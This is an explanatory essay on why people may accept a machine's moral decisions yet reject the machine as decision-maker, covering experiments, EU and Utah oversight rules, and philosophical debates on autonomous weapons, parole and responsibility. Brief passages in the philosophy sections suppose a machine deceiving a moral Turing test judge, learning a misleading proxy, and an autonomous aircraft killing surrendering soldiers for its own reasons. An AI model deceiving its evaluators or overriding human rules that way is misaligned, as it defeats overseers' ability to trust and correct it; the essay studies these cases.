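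The experiments on sharing money are a rough test of the accountability explanation. If workers wanted somebody to blame, they should have preferred even the human who faced a penalty for changing the rule, but few did. But a person who merely carries out a rule is not very satisfying to blame, and the sums at stake were small. The result might be different for decisions about parole or surgery.

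### What one good decision shows about the next

A parole decision-maker rules on many cases, so a sensible person would want to know how it will handle the next hundred. One good decision may not reassure them, since participants in Myers and Everett's research on advisers seemed to treat an AI's good advice as partly luck.

People appear to give a machine's bad behaviour more weight than its good behaviour. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports experiments on moral spillover, in which one agent's wrongdoing changes opinions of others like it. The spillover persisted for AI but not for humans, possibly because people see AI systems as more alike. If people discount a machine's successes and hold one machine's failures against all machines, they could approve of many decisions machines make and still be reluctant to accept machines as decision-makers.

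Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine studies, with 3,895 participants, which found that people infer good morals from high intelligence. A belief that a machine's morals are unknowable therefore doesn't explain why people reject it as a decision-maker. In one study, participants read about a person called Tom or a system called OmegaAI, whose intelligence rose rapidly because of a scientific breakthrough. The description didn't mention any change in morals, but perceived morality rose by about 0.2 points for Tom and 1.1 for OmegaAI on a seven-point scale.

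In another study, they separated *moral competence*, such as understanding moral norms and predicting harm, from *moral motivation*, such as wanting to help others and avoid harming them. They told participants that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those goals are. Greater intelligence raised perceived moral competence by about 2.4 points for both Tom and OmegaAI. It also raised perceived moral motivation, by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.7 for OmegaAI. Many AI safety researchers would call it a mistake to infer moral motivation from intelligence, since a system can become better at reaching its goals without acquiring better goals.

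When HealthComp makes a good choice, people get evidence that it can find the right answer, but perhaps less evidence that it cares about patients. People who want a decision-maker to do both could approve of the choice and still not want HealthComp to make it. Consistent with this, Myers and Everett found that expected moral motivation predicted trust better than expected moral competence did. Participants also saw less of both in AI than in humans.

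Their results also limit this explanation. Greater intelligence made people trust OmegaAI more but did not make it seem less dangerous. Evidence of ability can therefore improve a machine's standing even when its motives remain unclear. Still, people may be willing to take advice from a clever machine while remaining wary of putting it in charge.

### Which explanations produce a gap

Worries about accountability and future conduct are the most natural explanations for why people might reject a machine as a decision-maker but accept its decision, because both concern cases other than the one people have just judged. But these explanations have the least experimental evidence. No study covered here changed who would answer for a machine's mistakes, or how predictable the machine was, and then measured people's judgments of both the machine and its decision.

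The explanation that people want a decider who can make exceptions has better support. When the sharing experiments changed the freedom to make exceptions, with real money at stake, the preference for humans disappeared. But if this explanation is right, people would reject the machine and accept its decision only where the rule gives an acceptable result. When a case calls for mercy and the machine shows none, they would object to both the machine and the decision.

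Of the two dimensions of mind, perceived experience is more likely to explain why people reject the decision-maker but not the decision. It affected whether people would let a human decide, but had no consistent effect on how wrong they found a machine's acts. Perceived agency seems to influence judgments of both the decision-maker and the decision, so it helps explain why people treat humans and machines differently, but not why the two judgments differ. The expectation that machines only count consequences mainly explains why people keep them away from moral trade-offs, though it could also lower ratings of the decision. By contrast, the idea that programming a death in advance makes it more deliberate applies directly to the decision.

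None of these explanations accounts for Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, in which most participants chose the algorithm but then liked its decisions slightly less than a human's. Something must have attracted them to the machine as a decision-maker, perhaps the belief that it has no motives of its own.

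## Does it matter whether the machine decides, advises or enforces rules?

People who don't want a computer to decide whether a child has a risky operation may still want the surgeon to consult it. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about surgery for Jason, the boy who faces paralysis. Four chose the computer, HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr. Jones after a recommendation from HealthComp.

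Nearly everyone wanted a human to make the decision, but about two thirds wanted the computer to have some part in it. Bigman and Gray describe the study as relatively inconclusive, and the list of options gives some reason for caution. A doctor advised by a computer has more information than an unadvised one and can ignore bad advice, so that option seems to have no downside. It is also a compromise between the other two, which may have attracted people with no firm view. Participants couldn't choose a computer advised by a doctor, so the study can't show whether they wanted a human to have the last word or just wanted two opinions. Kramer and colleagues had found in their surveys that people's preferences did not depend on whether a human could override the computer.

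It is harder to explain why the 32 people wanted the doctor to decide without the computer, since the doctor could have ignored its advice. Perhaps they doubted that a doctor would ignore it. They may also have distrusted the computer itself, as people in Myers and Everett's studies trusted an AI adviser less than a human who gave the same advice.

### Enforcing rules that people have already made

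A machine can advise people before a decision, but it can also have a moral compliance role afterwards, checking that people keep to a rule they have already accepted. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to machines in this role in five experiments.

A clothing company that has promised not to buy from suppliers who use forced labour needs someone to compare suppliers' statements with audit reports and record the results. That person has to know the relevant standards and where in the supply chain breaches are likely, and should have nothing to gain from a particular answer. But they don't have to work out whether forced labour is wrong. Banks already use AI in a similar way to look for money laundering, and a chatbot that refuses a forbidden request is applying a rule its makers chose.

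In the first four experiments, each participant read about a company where either an executive or a "self-learning" AI system called Evalu8 checked the company's ethical conduct. Both had completed ethics training, and the story described their tasks in identical words. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to buy from the company.

| Company | AI checks | Executive checks |
|---|---|---|
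| Athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| Milk | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| Bank (combined score) | 5.24 | 4.21 |
| Athletic shoes, repeated | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| Athletic shoes, checker with a record of misconduct | 3.49 | 3.19 |

The AI scored higher in every row. Nyilasy and colleagues included milk because shoppers rarely associate it with labour scandals, and the AI's advantage was no smaller for milk than for T-shirts. The gaps in the last two rows each fall just short of significance, but the overall preference for the AI was significant across the experiment's 601 participants (*p* = .013).

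People may want to buy a company's shoes without thinking that an AI should check its factories. The bank experiment, with 299 participants, measured that judgement more directly. Its score combined people's intention to bank there with three items on how appropriate the checker's role was. The researchers adapted these items from the permissibility scale on which machines had scored below humans in Bigman and Gray's research. The AI's advantage remained when they analysed intention and appropriateness separately.

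### Machines without ulterior motives

Most explanations for why people reject machines concern something a machine lacks, such as feelings or the freedom to make exceptions. Nyilasy and colleagues propose that people like a machine in a compliance role because it lacks a selfish reason to cheat, such as protecting a bonus or advancing a career.

Participants in the bank experiment rated the checker's ulterior motives on a scale from 1 to 7, and the AI scored 3.02 and the executive 4.36. In a mediation analysis, this difference accounted for roughly half of the AI's advantage. However, participants evaluated the company before they rated the checker's motives, and this question order weakens the analysis, as it did Bigman and Gray's analysis of perceived mind.

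The repeated shoe experiment was meant as a stronger test of whether people favour the AI because they think it has better motives. Some participants read that the checker, whether AI or human, had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. If motives explained the preference, giving both checkers the same bad record should have removed the AI's advantage. The advantage was still 0.30 points with the bad record, compared with 0.32 without it.

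That result doesn't rule out the explanation, because the attempt to equalise the motives failed. Even when participants knew about the misconduct, they rated the executive's motives as worse than the AI's (5.34 against 4.84). Nyilasy and colleagues take this as a sign that people deeply believe humans are prone to self-interest. The experiment can't settle whether that belief produces the preference for the AI, because it didn't remove the belief.

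The same data show that people think an AI can be corrupted. Misconduct raised the AI's score for ulterior motives from 2.89 to 4.84. It also lowered people's willingness to buy by about 1.35 points, whether the checker was an AI or a human. That drop was more than four times the difference between the AI and the human. An executive with a clean record scored much better than an AI with a bad one.

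### A human with a bonus at stake

The human in these four experiments was an employee of the company under scrutiny. The stories also drew attention to the temptation to cheat, and most stated that executives' pay depended on profits. Nyilasy and colleagues did this deliberately, because companies adopt compliance rules to restrain self-interest. But participants were therefore comparing an AI with a person who would earn more by ignoring breaches. The results might be quite different if the human were an outside auditor on a fixed fee, or if the AI's supplier could lose the contract by reporting too many breaches.

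The fifth experiment dropped the word "executive" and named the human Everett, so that both candidates had names. It still described the profits a clothing company could make by relaxing its labour standards. For half of the 302 participants, the company had already committed to outside standards, and the job was to apply them consistently. For the rest, the company had no such standards yet, and the job was to decide what they should be. Participants rated whether Evalu8 or Everett would produce more ethical outcomes on a slider from 0 (complete preference for the human) to 100 (complete preference for the AI).

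The average was 46.89 for enforcing rules and 34.47 for making them, a statistically significant but modest difference (*p* = .003, Cohen's *d* = 0.34). Participants' explanations also differed. When the AI enforced rules, 35% mentioned its lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% when it made them. The idea that moral situations need a human was more common when the AI made rules (52%) than when it enforced them (33%).

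However, the average rating of 46.89 for enforcing the rules is slightly on the human side of the scale and not reliably different from the midpoint of 50. Participants preferred a human for making the rules, but on average had no clear preference for who should enforce them. The AI no longer had the advantage seen in the first four experiments. This may be because participants compared the two side by side, because the question was different, or because Everett was not an executive with a bonus. The ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 points, so many participants had strong views in one direction or the other.

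The slider measures predictions about outcomes, not judgments about who ought to have the job. Someone could expect Evalu8 to catch more violations and still think that a person should sign the report.

The experiments on sharing earnings and on nursing robots also suggest that people don't generally like machines that apply rules. Most workers preferred a human who could change the rule over a computer that would simply apply it, and people judged the robot nurse more harshly than the human nurse for obeying the doctor.

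The difference may depend on whom people expect human discretion to help. The workers could hope that a human would depart from the rule in their favour, and the patient needed a nurse who would disobey. In the clothing company, an executive would probably depart from the rule to raise profits at the expense of labourers abroad. If so, people want a machine to enforce rules when they fear the exceptions a human would make, but want a human when they might need an exception themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues cite Castelo (2024), who found that people were more willing to let algorithms allocate resources where they saw human officials as corrupt, which fits the first part of this explanation.

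The boundary between enforcing rules and deciding them can also move. Rules are often ambiguous, and Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that applying them may take judgment. An AI that looks for forced labour might detect a suspicious pattern that no existing standard covers. Letting it act on that pattern gives it part of the job of deciding what counts as a violation, a job that participants preferred to give to Everett.

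### Laws that fix who decides

Some laws also treat the choice of decision-maker as separate from the decision. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

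If software alone refuses a loan to someone who plainly can't repay it, Article 22 applies even though the refusal is correct. It would not apply if a loan officer had refused the loan for the same reason. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, deal with whether the refusal itself was lawful, and they apply whether a loan officer or software made the decision.

Despite this right, a company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still put their own case, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. The exception for consent fits the finding that many people choose an algorithm for themselves when it offers them some benefit.

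Because of the word "solely", the article doesn't cover software that only advises a human. Companies could therefore try to avoid it by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that an agency can itself be making an automated decision when it calculates a credit score, if the lender who receives the score draws strongly on it. Software that gives advice can therefore legally count as making the decision if people nearly always follow that advice.

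In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital regulation. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the change would move the article away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". Member states then resisted the proposal, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise text no longer included the change to Article 22.

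Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't stop those systems from making decisions. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The high-risk uses listed in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* include those in education, employment, law enforcement and border management. The classification also depends on the system's role, so a system that would otherwise be high-risk can avoid it by performing only a narrow procedural task or preparing for a human assessment, provided that it doesn't profile people.

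These requirements are not yet in force. An amending regulation postponed them, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Neither article makes an exception for machines that decide well. A lender whose software had never made a mistake would have the same duties under Article 22 as one whose software often made them.

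### Earning a wider role in Utah

Utah has tried the opposite approach. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company for up to a year, with possible extensions, so that the company can test an AI product under supervision. In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health announced a pilot in which AI diagnoses acne in adults and issues new prescriptions. The company described the plan in a blog post, and ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) summarises the stages:

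| Stage | What physicians review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients (at least four weeks) | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| Up to 500 patients (at least eight weeks) | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human |

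To reach the next stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes pilots as moving out of supervision "on evidence, not on schedule". According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, a critical failure or severe adverse event returns the system to full physician review.

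In the first stage, the AI's role is close to that of Dr. Jones's adviser, and in the last it is close to HealthComp's. Utah therefore uses physicians' judgments of the system's decisions to determine how much it may decide. Many people already treat human professionals this way. A junior doctor, for example, works under close supervision before practising alone.

The evidence needed is fairly modest. If no serious adverse event occurs among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Because the AI can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels and must refer severe cases and pregnant patients to a human, that rate may be tolerable for acne, but it would not be for an operation like Jason's. The office is similarly less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Another drawback is that the target of 95% agreement measures how closely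 the system matches physicians, not how well patients do, so a system that prescribed better than physicians could fail it.

An earlier pilot, in which an AI made by Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for common medicines, shows how the office deals with generalising from past decisions. At first the system could qualify for lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. The office later required 250 within each group of medicines, so a good record with one group no longer counts towards lighter review for another.

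The Doctronic pilot also drew an objection to who was making the decisions. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that overseeing refills is "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners" and called on the state to suspend the program immediately. Eleven of the board's fourteen members had signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

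The letter doesn't mention any bad refills. About three months into the pilot, the state reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update that it knew of no serious safety incidents and that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request. Still, the board's complaint is partly a prediction of bad decisions. It argues that every refill needs a fresh assessment of side effects, doses and drug interactions, and warns that patients could otherwise stay on unsuitable medicine for years. The board also resented hearing of the agreement only after the system was live, which is a complaint about how the state chose the decider.

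The AI can take over more of the decisions as its record grows, but it never becomes responsible for them. A licensed physician remains the official prescriber at every stage, and every prescription goes out under that physician's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

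### Calls for humans to keep the final say

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, Catholic World News reported. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. The decisions he listed closely match those that Americans in Eriksson and colleagues' survey found least acceptable for AI to make, which were launching nuclear weapons and sentencing criminals.

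On 30 November the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The statement published by his office covered AI that improves itself without human direction, as well as who should make particular decisions. Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and related matters during its G20 presidency in 2027.

How much such commitments would change depends on what counts as oversight. The term can mean that two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out, or that one physician looks at a tenth of them each month.

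## Can it be right to reject a decision-maker whose decisions are right?

People can be right to reject a decision-maker whose decision was right, such as a judge who rules fairly on a company while owning shares in it. But the rule against such judges is mainly a safeguard against bad verdicts, since judges with money at stake tend to favour themselves and outsiders can rarely prove it. If the only objection to machines is of this kind, it should disappear once a machine decides well enough.

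To see whether anything else counts against machines, suppose again that the parole committee and the computer CompNet release the same six prisoners and give the same written reasons. Suppose they would also agree about every future file, so that CompNet is no more likely than the committee to free a dangerous man or keep a reformed one in prison. *Against Moral Deference* (2026), an essay in a student philosophy journal, takes up Eisikovits and Feldman's related question of whether any "residual discomfort" would remain if AI decisions became fairer than typical human ones.

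Some philosophers' theories imply that CompNet's decisions would lack nothing that matters morally. Others think the decisions would still lack the right reasons, someone accountable for them, or proper authority. Much of the debate is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each attack, so the arguments need some adjustment to apply to parole.

### Judging machines by what they do

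In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) defend a concept of moral agency that requires no mind. An agent, in their sense, responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules by which it responds. They assess it at a *level of abstraction*, a choice of which features to observe. The agent is morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold for those features, and evil if any action violates it.

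For parole, the features might be the input files and output decisions, and the threshold might be that nobody with a recent history of violence gets parole. CompNet and the committee would then both pass or both fail. Floridi and Sanders call their approach "mind-less morality" and keep it separate from responsibility. They think that animals and organisations can also be moral agents without free will or mental states.

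The result depends on which features the observer picks. If the observer looks only at lists of released prisoners, a committee that drew names from a hat and got lucky would look as good as a careful one. An observer who also looks at how the decider reads the files would see a difference between those committees, and might see one between a committee and CompNet too. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether the committee and CompNet are morally alike, because people can still disagree about which features matter. A defender could reply that only the features that affect prisoners and the public should count, but this assumes the point in dispute.

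People also disagree about where the threshold should be. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Reiter, Norman and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten recent papers on whether machines should make moral decisions. In one, van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that people will never all agree on which ethical theory to program. In another, Formosa and Ryan reply that humans disagree about ethics too, and that the results of using such machines matter more than whether each decision is correct.

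*Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* raises a different worry, that people could have less use for older moral concepts if they call anything that behaves acceptably "moral". People already call phones and cars "smart" without believing that they are thoughtful or wise, and they have less and less use for those older ideas. Floridi and Sanders accept that counting machines as moral agents is the main drawback of their approach.

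In 2000 the philosophers Allen, Varner and Zinser suggested a practical test based on behaviour, the *moral Turing test*. A judge discusses morality with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Because talking about morality is different from acting morally, they also considered giving the judge anonymous descriptions of what a human and a machine had done. But the judge might identify a machine because it behaved *better* than a human. In the "comparative" version of the test, the judge therefore says whether one of the two is less moral, and the machine passes if it isn't judged to be worse than the human. GPT-4 did well enough in Aharoni and colleagues' source-blind test to meet this standard, at least for written explanations.

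Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the moral Turing test measures conversation, not morally significant action. The objection is fair for experiments in which a machine only writes paragraphs, but less fair for the version that uses descriptions of conduct.

Arnold and Scheutz, whose 2016 criticism Thomas and Hussain cite, think that a test based on imitation is flawed even when it covers actions. A machine might deceive the judge or reach acceptable answers through poor reasoning. CompNet might, for example, learn to release men whose files are neatly typed, because good lawyers type neatly and also take the strongest cases. A judge who saw only its decisions would find them sensible until it refused to release a reformed prisoner with a messy file. Arnold and Scheutz instead want *verification*, in which designers build a transparent reasoning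 process that lets people reliably predict what the system will do.

Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, argues that a machine that passes the test can act morally, though a machine that fails might still be able to. After Diane Proudfoot criticised this position, Bohn defended it again in 2025. The main problem with such a test is that a machine might deceive the judge. A more capable machine would pass more easily but would also be better at deception, so its success would be weaker evidence that it can act morally.

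If verification showed that CompNet relies on neat typing, that would be a reason to doubt its future decisions. But the example assumes that those decisions will match the committee's, so anyone who still prefers the committee needs an objection that doesn't depend on CompNet making mistakes.

### Deciding for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, think that the widespread aversion to autonomous weapons is justified but that philosophers have often defended it badly. Their first argument is that moral judgment can't be reduced to a set of formal rules, so a machine that follows such rules will make moral mistakes. They point out that even the utilitarian John Stuart Mill thought rules of conduct would always need exceptions. This argument is weaker against modern systems that learn from examples,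 and because it depends on the machine making mistakes, it gives no reason to reject one whose decisions are right.

Purves and colleagues' second argument would apply even to a machine that made no moral mistakes. They compare an autonomous weapon, which doesn't act for moral reasons at all, to a sociopathic soldier who attacks only legitimate targets but is unmoved by the moral reasons for sparing anyone else. They also imagine a racist soldier who fights in a just war out of hatred and kills only people he is permitted to kill. They think there is something wrong with sending either man to war, although a decent soldier would have attacked the same targets.

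A committee member may vote to release a man because he has reformed and it would be wrong to keep him in prison any longer. The same evidence of reform can cause CompNet to release him, but Purves and colleagues would deny that CompNet acts *for* that reason. On the theories they discuss, acting for a reason requires some attitude, such as a belief that a fact counts in favour of the act, and they don't think machines have such attitudes.

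One reply is that people often accept good decisions from others whose motives are bad or unknown. A surgeon may operate for the money, and a tired parole board member may vote to release a prisoner in order to get home. People would not send the prisoner back to his cell on learning this, and few parole systems could work if every board member had to prove that their motives were good.

Purves and colleagues partly answer this. They accept that some sociopaths will get into any army because screening is imperfect, but they think deliberately deploying large numbers of them would be much worse. Using CompNet for every parole case would also be a deliberate policy. They also argue that intentions matter when people act in an official role, such as a police officer on duty. Laws may ignore motives because they are hard to discover, so this doesn't show that motives are morally irrelevant.

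The comparison with soldiers still has weaknesses. The racist soldier's hatred is an insult to the people he kills, whereas CompNet has no contempt for anyone. The sociopath is a closer match, but some of the unease about him surely comes from fear of what he would do if he thought he could get away with it. That fear is hard to set aside, even in a story where he never does anything wrong.

A lottery for school places is perhaps a better comparison. It picks one child over another for no reason, but people can accept it because the officials who set it up had good reasons. A government might likewise have good reasons for using CompNet, such as treating similar prisoners alike. Defenders of the committee could respond that a lottery is acceptable only when the candidates have equal claims, while a prisoner is owed a judgment about his own case.

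Purves and colleagues call their objection *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against using the machine but can be outweighed by other reasons, for example if the machine makes far fewer mistakes than humans. The objection would therefore favour the committee if the committee and CompNet produced the same list, but it might be outweighed if CompNet kept fewer reformed men in prison.

They also accept that their argument has an awkward implication for landmines. An "intelligent" landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians would choose whom to kill without acting for the right reasons, so it would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary landmine. They agree, though, that the intelligent mine would be morally better in another respect because it would spare civilians.

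The objection is most plausible where people care about the decider's attitude, as in killing, punishment or mercy. It seems less important for a car's position in its lane. Purves and colleagues hope that the objection doesn't count against driverless cars, but they accept that any good objection to autonomous weapons may also apply to civilian machines. Greater accuracy could outweigh the objection, but answering it would take a machine that really understood moral reasons and acted on them. They suggest that if such a machine were an excellent moral agent, people might even be required to let it make all their moral decisions.

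### Whose dilemma is it?

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, thinks the problem is more fundamental than a lack of motives. Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his father's organs could save three people. If treatment continues, his father will probably live for another decade in worse health. Adam consults an app that very accurately predicts what a panel of ethics experts would advise. He follows its advice and sleeps easily that night.

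Sparrow expects most readers to find Adam's behaviour shallow, yet nobody would criticise Brian for using an app to calculate the cost of his mortgage. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that the cases differ because anyone could do Brian's calculation for him, whereas Adam's dilemma is essentially his own. Adam can ask for advice, but any remorse he later feels will be about *his* decision.

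Good moral advice also gets some of its weight from the life of the person who gives it. The same sentence can be profound from someone who has faced a similar choice and banal on a tea towel. According to Sparrow, a machine has no life that could show it understands what is at stake. It can't be ruined by guilt or transformed by forgiveness, so none of its decisions is a moral decision for the machine itself.

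In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) changes the story to produce the opposite reaction. In this version, an AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam can't decide, time is running out, and he considers flipping a coin. Hal infers from its data that Adam needs help and offers advice. On reflection, Adam agrees that Hal, which knows him best, is best placed to help. Gogoshin thinks this deserves no criticism and that Adam remains fully responsible for what he does.

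Gogoshin also doubts that a moral agent must be capable of remorse. Humans may learn to behave well through remorse, but it may not be the only way to learn. Most wrongdoing comes from weakness of will, selfishness or inattention rather than from ignorance of what is right, and a machine might be less prone to these failings. A moral message can also be worth taking seriously when its source is not a moral agent, as when it is printed on a tea towel.

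Hal's advice is useful because it reflects Adam's values, so the story supports using machines as advisers more than as decision-makers. Gogoshin acknowledges that giving sound advice doesn't show that Hal is ethical. But the example suggests that Adam's mistake in the original story was a lack of thought, and he could have made the same mistake by obeying a priest.

Unlike Adam's dilemma, a parole decision belongs to an office, so if one committee member falls ill, another can take over the case. This makes it a little more like Brian's mortgage. Sparrow could reply that whoever takes over still faces a moral choice and could feel remorse if the released man killed somebody. But Sparrow accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and can show more or less respect for people. So what CompNet lacks doesn't make its list of prisoners any worse.

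Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, distinguishes a full moral agent from a "functionally moral system" and finds that critics such as Sparrow don't always make clear which one they consider impossible. A functionally moral CompNet would reliably do the right thing without being a full moral agent. That may be all people need for many public decisions, but a son deciding about his father's life needs more.

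Sparrow doubts that better technology could meet the objection. People could recognise remorse in a machine only if it had a face, a body and a place in their daily lives, and Sparrow suspects it would then be unclear whether it was a machine.

### Who can answer for the decision?

Sparrow's best-known argument about machines concerns responsibility. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has its own reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and has not malfunctioned. A human who did this would be tried for war crimes, but it is unclear whom to try when the aircraft does it.

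The programmers built a system meant to make its own choices, which they could not fully predict. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not order the attack. Putting the machine on trial seems pointless. Sparrow concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible, a problem philosophers call the *responsibility gap*.

This argument applies even when the weapon commits no crime. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if somebody accepts responsibility, or can be held responsible, for each decision to kill an enemy. Without that, he says, an army treats its enemies "like vermin". A dead soldier's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, even if he was a legitimate target. If the same principle applies to prisons, a prisoner is entitled to have a person answer for keeping him there, even when CompNet is right not to release him.

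The most common reply is that people can answer for the machine. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that armies already divide responsibility among people at different levels of the chain of command, and can do the same for autonomous weapons. Other philosophers propose that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. For parole, a minister could sign such a commitment before CompNet reviewed any files.

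That may be unfair to the minister, who could neither foresee nor prevent a particular mistake. The law sometimes makes people liable without fault, but legal liability isn't the same as moral blame. But nobody forces a minister to use CompNet, and a person can answer for choosing to run a known risk. Sparrow's 2021 paper comes close to this reply. It concludes that the designers or users of AI become responsible for what it does in situations they couldn't anticipate, and that this may be a strong reason not to use it when the stakes are high.

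*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* disputes that there could be a responsibility gap. Such a gap would require a weapon that is enough of an agent to relieve its makers of responsibility but not enough of one to bear responsibility itself, which the paper considers incoherent. Either the weapon is a product of human choices, and people should share responsibility for it as they do for other things they do together, or it is an agent and can answer for its own acts. The same criticism applies to Purves and colleagues, who treat machines as able to make decisions but not to act for reasons.

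Sparrow had anticipated something like this, and suggested that advanced machines would probably occupy a "grey area" between tools and full moral agents. Such cases aren't obviously incoherent, since young children make choices that their parents don't fully control, yet people don't hold the children fully responsible. But the example also shows how to fill the gap in responsibility, because parents have a duty to supervise their children and must answer for neglecting it.

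The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that robots in war will sometimes make mistakes, and that a useful robot should recognise when people blame it and respond appropriately. This might improve the robot's next decision, but a bereaved family might still want more than that. Reiter and colleagues cite research by Nyholm suggesting that people prefer retribution against individuals rather than objects.

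*The Testimony Gap* (2025), which Sparrow co-wrote, makes a more recent argument that applies directly to CompNet's written reasons. Its premise is that machines can't be held responsible for their outputs. On this view, making a claim is also an act, and the speaker has to answer for whether the claim is true. When CompNet prints that a prisoner "has admitted the robbery", nobody has asserted it until a person takes responsibility for the sentence. So even if the committee and CompNet print identical reports, only the committee has given the prisoner its reasons.

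An official could fix this by checking CompNet's report and signing it. The official would need time to check it properly, because a signature alone would give people someone to blame but little explanation. Sparrow argued in 2007 that human approval of each attack would avoid a similar problem with autonomous weapons for a while, but that the speed of battle would create pressure to let machines decide alone. Parole boards don't have a comparable need to hurry.

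The demand that somebody answer for a decision is strongest when the decision may seriously harm a person, and it applies as much to wrongly refusing parole as to firing a missile. It matters much less when an algorithm divides a few euros. A more capable machine would make fewer mistakes, but its makers might be even less able to predict the ones that remained. Institutions can do more than engineers to ensure that somebody answers, by deciding beforehand who must explain, apologise and pay compensation.

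### Being right and having authority

Suppose a retired parole officer studies the files at home and always reaches better decisions than the parole committee. Nobody would think this entitles her to release prisoners. In political philosophy, *legitimacy* is the right to make decisions that bind other people, and being correct doesn't give anyone that right.

The philosopher David Estlund had used this idea to argue against rule by experts, or *epistocracy*. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) extended it to algorithms. An *algocracy* is a system in which algorithms limit people's opportunities to take part in and understand public decisions. Danaher distinguishes two reasons people may not understand an algorithm. An agency may hide one that outsiders could otherwise understand, a problem that publication would solve. Or the algorithm may be *opaque*, so that people couldn't follow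 its reasoning even with full access to it. Danaher considers opacity at least as serious a threat to legitimacy as secrecy.

CompNet's printed reasons might not help, because they may be a plausible summary that has little to do with how it reached the decision. But committee members can also give reasons that aren't their real ones, and they can't inspect their own brains. Prisoners don't elect the committee and may have little influence over it. So part of the complaint against CompNet also applies to parole as it already works. At a hearing, though, a prisoner can at least question the people who will decide and try to change their minds.

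In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) replies that opacity alone doesn't make a decision illegitimate. When human officials govern opaquely, they violate their duties to the public and the public's rights against them. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that standards designed for human government can't simply be applied to government by algorithm.

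This removes one argument against CompNet but doesn't give it any authority. It also leaves out the people who installed CompNet, who do have duties to the public. Even if CompNet can't violate those duties, a government might violate them by choosing a system nobody could understand.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examined several possible grounds for a legal right to a human decision, which European data protection law partly provides. These grounds included accuracy and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons. Huq concluded that none of them justifies such a right in general, and proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. This would let people challenge a machine that was inaccurate or discriminatory.

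Anyone who defends a human decision on grounds of legitimacy also has to consider the people whom worse decisions harm. Suppose the committee wrongly keeps ten out of every hundred reformed prisoners in prison, and CompNet only four. Keeping the committee would then leave six more of them in prison. It would be hard to tell those six that they have lost nothing morally important because the right sort of body decided their cases.

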